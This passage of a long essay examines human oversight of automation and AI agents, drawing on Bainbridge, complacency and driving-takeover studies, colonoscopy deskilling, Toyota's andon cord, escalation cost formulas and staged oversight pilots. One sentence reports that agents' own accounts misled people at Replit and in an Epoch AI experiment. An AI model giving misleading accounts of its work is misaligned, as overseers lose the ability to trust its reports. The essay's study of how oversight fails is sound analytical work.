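The operator then gets out of practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the plants of the time depended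 on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never get that experience.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to intervene at once doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing laboratory research from 1950, writes that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large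 to correct, which is a physical version of a silent failure.

Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody knows about, so training has to teach general strategies. Training may therefore be most expensive for the systems that least often need a person to step in. In the earlier cost formula, *C*, the cost of keeping a person on call, may go up as *n*, the number of exceptions, goes down.

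These findings don't all apply equally well to office work. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". A plant operator may have only seconds to act, but a clerk can hold a payment for a day, read the contract and phone the supplier. That gives a clerk who is out of practice time to recover some of the lost knowledge, provided they know the payment needs holding.

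Later researchers have also objected to treating people mainly as a weak component. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human variability is an indispensable asset, and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. The order processors in Strong and Miller's study fit this view, since they had unwritten knowledge of customers.

### Missing the failures of reliable automation

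Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested how well people catch an automated system's mistakes. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults occurred on the gauges, and the software corrected most of them. Participants knew it could miss some, and they had to spot those and press a key within ten seconds.

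For some participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of this group, and nine of 16 for the other half. For the rest, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After four blocks, people with the changing software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Detection stayed low among people with the constant software. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, those people improved but still didn't catch up.

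When the software's reliability stayed constant, people with the more reliable version missed about as large a share of its failures as people with the less reliable one. Whether reliability stayed constant seems to have mattered more than how high it was. However, even the better version missed a fault every five minutes on average, while a clerk looking for 20 unforeseen invoices a month would see about one per working day. The researchers suspected that people would also be complacent about software that was 99% reliable, but they didn't test it.

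*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives a fuller account, reporting two experiments with 40 people in which the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied, at least over half an hour in which failures were frequent. They did badly when two other tasks competed for their attention. Anyone who oversees an agent alongside their normal work is likely to be in a similar position.

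The 1992 report includes a more encouraging experiment on taking work back from software. Another 24 people did the three jobs by hand for ten minutes. For most of them, software then took over one job for ten minutes before they resumed it, and they repeated this cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance after people returned to manual work. Ten minutes is too short to forget much, but the result suggests that people can hand work back and forth without harm if they regularly do it themselves.

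### Endsley's conundrum

*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, calls the general problem an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over. In the slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley links this to trust, poor monitoring, less feedback and the operator's passive role.

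Better automation can make reviewers less attentive without making the whole system worse. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 10,000 invoices wrong and an alert reviewer catches 80 of them, leaving 20. A better agent gets only ten wrong, and its bored reviewer catches two, leaving eight. The company is better off, although the reviewer now contributes almost nothing. If the new agent had only halved the mistakes to 50, and the reviewer had relaxed enough to catch only half of those, 25 would have remained, five more than with the original agent.

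A modest improvement can therefore be more dangerous than a large one. The example also shows how the fourth premise could fail even if people remain just as capable. The bored reviewer might resolve all ten bad invoices correctly if somebody pointed them out, but prevents only two mistakes a month. Unless those two are very expensive, the company can hardly justify the reviewer's salary.

### Taking back the wheel

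Research on partly automated cars has produced the most data on taking over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from an alert or hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. Individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study in which drivers got a 60-second countdown and had little reason to hurry.

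Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%.

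Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, young drivers in heavy traffic took 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in this experiment followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for such data, about one takeover in 90 would take longer than seven seconds, and one in 1,000 would take longer than nine. A manufacturer that allowed twice the average would still give some drivers too little time.

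Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the analysis of 129 studies measured how quickly drivers took over, rather than how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds but swerves into the next lane would still count as fast. Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers overreact when they have very little time, and that more time leads to steadier driving and fewer accidents. Beyond some point, extra time adds little, and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise either put the useful minimum for a fully distracted driver at about seven seconds or suggested that ten was adequate.

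These studies are better evidence of how people handle short deadlines than of how they handle exceptions. The usual hazard in the experiments, such as a crashed car blocking the lane, is easy to recognise once the driver looks up, and an ordinary driver knows what to do. An AI agent working in accounts payable rarely needs an answer within seconds. Waymo avoids most of the problem of urgent takeovers by having its remote staff advise the car while its software keeps driving.

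The effect of alerts probably applies to office work better than the takeover times do. Drivers did reasonably well when the car detected the problem and warned them early enough. A clerk gets no such warning when an agent pays the wrong company after a supplier splits in two.

### Endoscopists after months with AI

Medicine offers a rare test of whether experts get worse at their job after working with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

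Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

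There are good reasons to doubt that the study proves AI erodes skill, although it became well known as proof. Poland had suspended its screening programme during the second period, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, although these were too rare for the study to rule out a change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

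"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if AI did cause the drop. These doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and it would be odd for them to lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such software become less motivated and focused when they work without it. A lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial supports that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the levels in the table aren't directly comparable between countries.

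| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' performance hardly changed. The inexperienced ones found more polyps while they had the software. Afterwards, they did about as well as before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the doctors. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small lasting effect.

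The two studies, which share an author, may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last phase, but the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm wears off after doctors stop using the software. That would only partly reassure a company with an AI agent, because its staff are in the same position as the Polish doctors. They have the agent for most cases and have to manage without it for a few.

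Other evidence is mixed in quality but mostly more hopeful. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring, detection without AI held steady over three years and the best doctors improved, though doctors may improve over that time anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better examinations. This counts against Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, but the study assessed only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

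The growths these doctors were looking for aren't exceptions in the sense used here, because finding them is the routine purpose of the examination and they turn up in about a quarter of patients. If attention slips even for something this common, it might slip more for an invoice that appears once in 500. But that is a guess, since a strange case may also be easier to notice than a small polyp.

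### Approving what an AI agent proposes

People often supervise AI agents by approving a plan before the agent carries it out. Friedrichsen describes plans that often run to more than 50 or 100 lines, sometimes several hundred, written in a confident tone and usually correct. Any mistake may come somewhere after line 100. A programmer who received 50 plans of 100 lines in a day would need about seven hours to read them at five seconds per line. The programmer will therefore skim, and after a week without problems may approve most plans out of habit.

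Friedrichsen's claim is plausible and fits the experiments with the gauges, but no measurements accompany it. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of its programming agent approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. The data don't show how many mistakes these users missed.

A company could test whether reviewers catch an agent's mistakes by slipping plans with known mistakes into the review queue, in a copy of the system where they can't do damage, and counting how many are approved. Approval counts alone aren't enough, because a quick approval may reflect justified trust or a failure to read. The company would also have to count the good plans that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects half of all plans will catch many mistakes but also block much of the agent's useful work.

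Supervising an agent can be more active than watching a gauge, which may make it easier to take over. Friedrichsen notes that supervisors also have to set direction, choose tasks and correct course, and complains that hardly anyone is trained for this. Someone who has just broken a job into parts and explained it to an agent probably knows more about the state of the work than an operator who has only watched a gauge. The flight-simulation and driving experiments may therefore overstate the problem for programmers who direct their agents closely, and apply better to a clerk who clicks through payments the agent has prepared.

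### Comparing the agent, the person and the pair

Suppose an agent working alone resolves 70 of 100 exceptions correctly and a practised accountant working alone resolves 90. The fourth premise seems to hold, but we can't predict from these scores how well the accountant would do when supervising the agent. If the accountant catches only three of the agent's 30 mistakes, the pair resolves 73. If the accountant stays alert, catches 27 and never overrules a correct decision, the pair resolves 97. An experiment therefore has to test the agent alone, the accountant alone and the two together on the same exceptions.

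A person and a machine together can also do worse than the person alone. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which computer assistance reduced performance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer gave them extra work. A supervisor can reverse a correct decision, as Waymo's remote worker may have done at the school bus. A fair test therefore has to score the final result, including any correct decisions that the person reversed.

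The results also depend on who is tested. AI appeared to raise the Polish doctors' detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3% when compared with their AI-free days in the same period. It appeared to lower the rate from 28.4% to 25.3% when compared with their work before the software arrived, although that difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by using the first kind of comparison. An experiment with accountants would need one group who still match invoices by hand, to show what people can do, and another who have spent months supervising an agent, to show how a company's on-call person would perform.

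The exceptions must also be as rare as they are at work. If half the invoices in a test are strange, reviewers will be watching for problems. At the accounts department's rate of 0.2%, a test with 300 unforeseen exceptions would need 150,000 invoices, which would take 2,500 hours to review at a minute each. Planting extra exceptions would shorten the test but make the reviewers more alert than usual. Bainbridge also warns that people will stop trusting a machine if it seems to fail more often than it really does.

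## Designing the hand-over from agent to person

A company can't do much about the limits of human attention, but it can decide when its agents signal for help, who responds, and what state the work is in when that person takes over. Toyota has worked on this problem for decades in factories where both workers and machines signal for help.

### Toyota's stop cord

Toyota's principle of *jidoka*, which the company loosely translates as "automation with a human touch", goes back to a device, developed in 1896, that stopped a loom when a thread broke. Modern machines also stop when they detect something abnormal, and a signal board called an andon lights up. To build such a machine, engineers first do the job by hand and learn what can go wrong, so the machine stops only for problems that somebody has already identified. The sentinels that Klein and Dellarocas built have the same limit.

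The cord above the assembly line covers more, because a worker can pull it for anything that looks wrong. A Harvard Business School case study set in 1992 describes the procedure at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. According to a student's summary on the Brazilian site CIMM, each of the plant's 353 assembly stations had a green line on the floor where a worker's job on a car began and a red line where it ended, 57 seconds later. A yellow line between them marked the point by which the worker should have done 70% of the job.

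A worker who had fallen behind at the yellow line, or had any other problem, pulled the cord. A light flashed, loud music played and the board showed the number of the station. The team leader ran over and, if the problem was fixable on the spot, pulled the cord again to cancel the alarm. Otherwise, that segment of the assembly line stopped when the car reached the red line, and the group leader came over as well.

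A pull is therefore a request for help with a deadline. If the worker pulls at the yellow line, the leader has about 17 seconds. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) gives Toyota's two reasons for letting the line run until then. The delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem, and it keeps the stations in step if the line does stop, because everyone else has finished their job on the car in front of them.

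According to the Harvard case, an average team member pulled the cord about a dozen times per shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line. That makes over 9,000 pulls a day for the 769 people in assembly. Other counts are lower. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, gives 5,000 a day, citing the plant's virtual tour. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) cites a BBC article that reported 2,000 a week, compared with two a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. The figures come from different years and may not count the same thing. Even so, the lowest Toyota figure is a thousand times Ford's, and Ford's workers surely had more than two problems a week. Lean Blog blames fear and mistrust at Ford.

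### Frequent calls and rare emergencies

At Georgetown a team usually had four members and a leader. With each member pulling the cord a dozen times a shift, the leader answered about 48 calls in 450 working minutes, or one every nine minutes. Leaders also took over a station when a member had to leave the line. They were in practice and knew the state of the work, unlike the operators Bainbridge worried about.

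When calls are frequent and a false alarm takes only a few seconds of a leader's time, a worker can also pull the cord on a mere suspicion. If calls are reserved for emergencies, the worker has to be fairly sure first, and by then the faulty part may be under three others. The group leader can learn from 48 calls a shift which stations keep causing trouble, but can learn very little from one emergency a year.

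The arrangement is expensive. 鈴木 (2019), in *操業開始から11年目のトヨタ自動車ケンタッキー工場（TMMK）*, a record of a 1999 visit to the plant, reports one team leader for every 4.3 workers. The assembly line ran for 96–97% of its scheduled time, so stops took up about 14 to 18 minutes of a shift. The share had stayed at 90–93% until the plant added 20 stations to reduce strain injuries. The line then stopped less often, so the extra workers didn't lower its efficiency. The plant also kept a few cars between segments of the line as a buffer, so a stop in one segment didn't immediately halt the next.

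The cord's own contribution is hard to measure, since Toyota has never run a plant with its other methods but no cord. Many defects also get past the cord. Inspectors at Georgetown found 1.2 to 1.5 defects per finished car, five to six times as many as at Toyota's Tsutsumi plant in Japan, where team leaders and workers had much more experience. Typical defects were forgotten steps and wrongly fitted parts. A worker who doesn't know that a step is missing has no reason to call anyone, and an agent that pays the wrong half of a split supplier is in the same position.

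If a company copied Toyota's ratio and assigned one person to every four agents, it would lose much of what it hoped to save, so its agents have to be more selective about when they ask for help.

### When an agent should ask

Suppose a mistake costs *L* and a review costs *c*. On a given case, the agent errs with probability *p* and the reviewer with probability *r*. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is *pL*. If it escalates, the company pays for the review and still bears the reviewer's mistakes, which comes to *c* + *rL*. Escalating is cheaper when

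(*p* − *r*)*L* > *c*.

If a mistake costs $500 (*L*), a review costs $5 (*c*) and the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time (*r*), the agent should escalate any case on which it has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. Half of that threshold comes from the cost of the review and half from the reviewer's own mistakes. If a mistake costs $50,000, the threshold falls only to 1.01%, because a reviewer who is wrong as often as the agent doesn't reduce the expected loss, however much a mistake costs.

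The reviewer's error rate also depends on how the review works. If the reviewer skims the agent's proposal and catches only a fifth of its mistakes, *r* is 0.8*p* and the threshold rises to 5%. People monitor reliable machines poorly, so this error rate may be more realistic than a fixed 1%. Following the rule then means fewer reviews, which is correct on cost but leaves the company with more mistakes. Improving the review would usually be better.

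The bigger weakness is that somebody has to estimate *p*. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of error on 9,980 of the month's invoices and a 50% chance on the 20 unforeseen ones, so its average error rate is 0.2%. If it reports 0.2% for every invoice, it never escalates, and the 20 unforeseen invoices cost the company about $5,000 a month. Sending only those 20 to a person would have cost $200, including the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p* rises on the invoices it is likely to get wrong, and in tests models have often guessed when they should have abstained.

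A company can therefore add triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence. It might require a review whenever a supplier's name, tax number or bank account differs from the last invoice. This would catch many split suppliers even if nobody had anticipated a split. If the trigger fires on 3% of invoices, the reviews cost $1,500 a month, which is worthwhile if they prevent more than three $500 mistakes a month. Each company has to find out from its own records whether they do.

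Random checks are unlikely to catch the few invoices that the agent should have escalated but didn't. Reviewing 200 unescalated invoices a month costs $1,000 and has only a 33% chance of including even one of the 20 it missed. Random checks are better for measuring how often the agent fails on routine work.

### Learning to defer

In 1970 C. K. Chow studied a version of this problem, working out when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case at a fixed penalty instead of guessing. Later work on "learning to defer" also considered the person who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained models to account for that person's likely mistakes as well as the models' own.

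The system learns from past cases that include both the correct answer and the answer a person gave, so it can estimate *p* and *r* for each case instead of using one average. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of error on each of two invoices. The first doesn't match a goods receipt, and an accountant gets it wrong 1% of the time, so a review is well worth $5. The second has 300 lines in three currencies, and a tired accountant gets it wrong 12% of the time. A fixed 2% threshold would send both to the accountant, but a system that had learned to defer would send only the first.

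Training can also divide the work between the model and the person. If the accountant is excellent at contract disputes, training can focus the model on arithmetic and teach it to hand over the disputes, even if it then performs worse on its own. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a training method that approaches the best division of work as the amount of data grows.

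These methods need examples of how people handled similar cases, and much of their testing has used simulated experts. A new kind of case has no such examples, so the estimate of *p* is again least reliable where the company most needs it. The estimate of *r* also goes out of date if the accountant spends a year mostly approving payments. In the invoice example, learning to defer is a good way to share out the 480 known deviations but a much weaker safeguard for the other 20.

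### How many people to keep on call

If a thousand agents each escalate one five-minute call to a person in an eight-hour day, they generate 5,000 minutes of calls. A person works 480 minutes, so the calls keep about 10 people busy. The company needs slightly more people than that because calls don't arrive evenly. The table uses a standard queueing formula from telephone exchanges, which assumes that calls arrive independently and that most are short and a few are long.

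| People on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 95% | 7 minutes |
| 12 | 87% | 1.7 minutes |
| 13 | 80% | 41 seconds |
| 15 | 69% | 9 seconds |

Adding two people cuts the average wait from seven minutes to under one, so a company that hires only enough staff for the average workload loses more from delays than it saves on wages.

The independence assumption fails when a single cause triggers many calls at once. If a bank changes its payment format overnight and calls rise tenfold, answering them would take about 104 people. With 13 on duty, if each agent waits for an answer before going on, about seven-eighths of the agents would soon be idle, much as Waymo's cars were in the San Francisco power cut. If the agents instead set the case aside and carry on, a two-hour event leaves nearly 2,200 unanswered calls. The 13 people have spare capacity for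 about 31 calls an hour, so they would need around 70 working hours to catch up.

Keeping 91 more people on duty all the time would cost about $29,000 a day at $40 an hour, which few companies would pay for an event that happens once a year. Grouping the calls is cheaper. If a thousand agents raise the same question about the same bank, one answer is enough, provided the software detects that the calls share a cause and a person can check that they do. The person should have more than five minutes to answer, because a mistake would affect all thousand cases at once.

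The agent's threshold for asking a person could also rise as the queue grows. If waiting adds $45 to the cost of each review, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to 11%. But whatever is causing the extra calls is probably also making the agent more likely to err. A company should decide beforehand which cases go ahead in a surge and which stay on hold, and rehearse the plan.

### Managers, maintainers and overload

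The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith described the same overload among human managers in *Organization Design: An Information Processing View* (1974). In his account, employees follow rules for the situations they expect and refer the rest to their manager. This works while exceptions are few. As the work becomes more uncertain, more cases go up the hierarchy, until managers can't answer them in time.

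Galbraith described four options for a company with more exceptions than its managers can handle. It can accept slack, such as longer deadlines, give a group everything it needs to settle its own cases, invest in better information systems for managers, or let employees deal directly with colleagues in other departments. Each option has drawbacks, but a company that chooses none of them gets slack anyway because work is finished late. The theory is supported by illustrations rather than measurements, but it fits agents well. In an accounts department, slack often does the least harm because most suppliers can wait another day.

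Anthropic's models search open-source programs for security flaws, and people check the findings and fix the code. Finding flaws is the models' routine task, so their reports aren't exceptions in the sense used here, but a queue of them behaves like a queue of exceptions. According to Anthropic (2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the programs' maintainers, some of them unreviewed, and knew of 629 that the maintainers had patched.

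*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower figure from the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not yet fixed. So maintainers had fixed somewhere between 4% and 12% of the flaws they received. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between early September and early November, the total number of findings grew by 11,813, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

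Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) finds that Anthropic's figures don't support all of VulnCheck's criticism of the project. The public count also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. But Anthropic agrees about the bottleneck. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings.

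At Toyota, pulling the cord and responding to it both take little effort. An AI agent's bug report is also easy to produce, but answering it takes much more work, often by volunteers. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had assessed or begun to assess and rated six as minor. The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but their count includes real bugs that a maintainer would never bother to fix.

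Ownership also matters. Anthropic says companies used one of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. This resembles Galbraith's second remedy, since nobody had to refer the flaws to an outsider.

Using AI to handle escalations might remove the bottleneck, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities. Few patches blocked every known line of attack without breaking something else. Many covered only some of the vulnerable code, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The vulnerabilities were complex and newer models have since come out, so the limit may be temporary. For now, a company that sends its agents' escalations to another agent needs to check that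 they are actually resolved.

### Stopping safely and undoing mistakes

An agent that has asked for help needs a safe state to wait in. Stopping a loom does no damage, but a car that stops at a junction may block an ambulance. Engineers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable state that a car can reach when it can't continue the trip. Designers of office agents need an equivalent for every stage of a job.

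Holding a payment is usually safe for a day or two. Stopping halfway through a change of supplier is less safe if the agent has closed the old account but not yet opened the new one. Databases handle this problem by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Toyota's red line does something similar on the factory floor. An agent can avoid leaving work half done by stopping only between complete steps and preparing every change before making any of them permanent.

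Stopping mostly causes delay. An early-payment discount may lapse, or a supplier may stop delivering. But a stopped invoice doesn't hold up the next one as a stopped car does, so the agent can carry on with other work. The evidence for safe stopping is strong for machines and databases, which have used it for decades, but weaker for agents, because no fixed list of safe states covers every tool an agent might use.

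Making actions reversible lowers the cost of a mistake but not its probability. Suppose the bank holds outgoing payments for a day, nine out of ten mistakes are found in that time, and cancelling a payment costs $50. The average mistake then costs $95 instead of $500. This raises the escalation threshold from 2% to about 6.3%, so the agent can settle more cases by itself without a better model.

Replit's separation of test databases from live ones follows the same logic. However, a waiting period helps only if a person or an automated check catches the mistake before the period ends. If a supplier has split in two and nobody notices that the wrong half is about to be paid, a day's delay only postpones the wrong payment by a day. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as emailing a supplier an admission of liability, which arrives within a second.

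### What the message has to contain

Toyota's board needs to show only a station number, because the leader can walk over and look at the car. Someone who takes over an agent's case can't see the problem that way, and may have dealt with 40 other cases since morning. The message has to give them a sense of what has been happening, which Bainbridge's operators used to get by coming in early.

For the split supplier, the hand-over message might read: "Two companies have billed for the same delivery, each under contract 88. Both payments are on hold. The company register shows that the supplier split in March. Which company holds the contract? If there is no answer by noon on Friday, the hold stays in place and a $120 discount lapses." The agent should attach the original invoices, the contract, the register entry and a list of everything it has already done, including emails it has sent.

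In the hand-over message, the agent asks one question and states what will happen if nobody answers. It leaves out its preferred answer, although designers could reasonably disagree with that choice. A recommendation saves time when it is right, but it also encourages the person to approve it without checking. One compromise is to show the recommendation only after the person has answered, though this slows the review.

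Attaching the original records matters because agents' own accounts can mislead, as they did at Replit and in Epoch AI's experiment. A person who reads only the agent's summary cannot check it against what the agent did.

Good messages take little effort to produce if the agent assembles them, and they may save people a lot of time. If poor messages stretched each call from five minutes to 15, the thousand agents would keep 31 people busy instead of 10. Direct evidence for the benefit is thin, though. Anthropic's security firms reproduce each flaw and write a report before it goes to a maintainer, which suggests that experts consider the preparation worth the effort, but nobody has compared those reports with raw ones on the same flaws.

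### Relaxing oversight in stages

A company can change its level of supervision over time. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

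The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a wrong choice can do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and makes the company responsible for monitoring. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the system causes. Because *L* therefore falls on the company as well as on the patient, the company has a reason to keep checking after fewer reviews are required.

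In the early stages, reviewing 500 patients at five minutes each takes a physician only about 42 hours. By the rule of three, finding no mistakes in 100 patients would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. Finding none in 500 would lower that limit to about 0.6%.

The physician's reviews are much less informative about rare cases than about common ones. If one patient in 500 has a complication that the designers didn't foresee, there is only an 18% chance that the first 100 patients include at least one such case, and a 63% chance that the first 500 do. The physician checks the system most closely when it has handled the fewest unusual cases, and the weekly sample will probably miss most of the later ones. The pilot is also too recent to show whether the stages work.

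Relaxing human review in stages, separately for each kind of case, would deal with part of this problem. An accounts department could stop approving ordinary invoices after the agent has handled a few hundred correctly, while a person continues to approve every change of bank details, because those are rarer and a mistake costs more. The department could also restore full review for a while whenever a new kind of exception appears. If the company replaces the model inside the agent, the count of correctly handled invoices should restart at zero.

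## Forecasts of how fast automation spreads

How fast automation spreads will depend partly on how quickly companies relax their oversight of agents. If exceptions are the main obstacle, forecasts that ignored them should have predicted faster automation than occurred. Many did, but cost and demand explain the errors about factory robots and jobs at risk better than exceptions do. Self-driving cars fit the exceptions explanation more closely. Some forecasts of AI capabilities, by contrast, predicted much slower progress than occurred.

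### Robots in American factories

At the end of 1982, American factories had about 7,000 robots. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, collected five forecasts of the number in 1990, which ranged from 75,000 to 150,000. They forecast 50,000 to 100,000 themselves. The number in September 1991 was 37,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991).

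WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reports that the total reached 53,000 in late 1994, and Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005* reports that it reached 158,000 after 2005. So the lowest forecast for 1990 came true about four years late and the highest about 15 years late.

Hunt and Hunt also quote a less sober forecast, a study by Pat Choate which warned that robots and foreign competition would displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, many of them before 1990. Another pair of forecasters expected 1.5 million robot technicians by that year, or at least ten for every robot. Hunt and Hunt expected each robot to eliminate about two jobs, so 37,000 robots would have eliminated about 74,000.

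The forecasters of the 1980s treated an exceptional growth rate as normal. Their five forecasts implied that the number of robots would grow by 35–45% a year. It grew by about 21% a year from the end of 1982 to 1991, which is fast for industrial equipment. The total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year over eight years, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls a very high rate for any complex technology.

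Forecasts of robot sales looked too cautious for a while. Ayres (1987), in *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, notes that robot sales in 1984 and 1985 were well above what one market research firm had predicted in 1983. Then carmakers cut back. GMFanuc, the largest seller of robots in the United States, lost $90 million in orders from carmakers that blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash.

Ayres attributes the slow start before 1983 to crude technology and the cost of fitting a robot to a job. This engineering work could cost up to twice as much as the robot itself and was harder in old plants than in new ones. A 1975 forecast of 24,000 robots by 1977 had missed by more than 80%. The US Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* adds that American labour was often cheaper than a robot, and that early American robots were too complicated. Tchijov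 found a similar cost problem with flexible manufacturing systems, which cost an average of $11.7 million in the United States and $7.8 million in Japan. The American systems were also more expensive at the same level of complexity.

None of these accounts mentions exceptions as a cause. Some of the engineering cost probably went on fixtures and sensors to deal with known deviations, so exceptions may have contributed indirectly. But Japan had 176,000 robots in 1991, nearly five times as many as the United States. If the two countries counted the same kinds of machine, a general inability to handle exceptions can't explain the difference, because Japanese robots would have had it too, and expensive and scarce labour is a better explanation.

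Exceptions are a more plausible explanation for the slow automation of assembly. General Motors planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990, including an increase from 17 to 5,000 in assembly. Hunt and Hunt warned that this depended on better technology or a reorganised factory floor. Assembly then became the department where automation stalled, although much of that was due to awkward parts and product variety.

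### Jobs at risk

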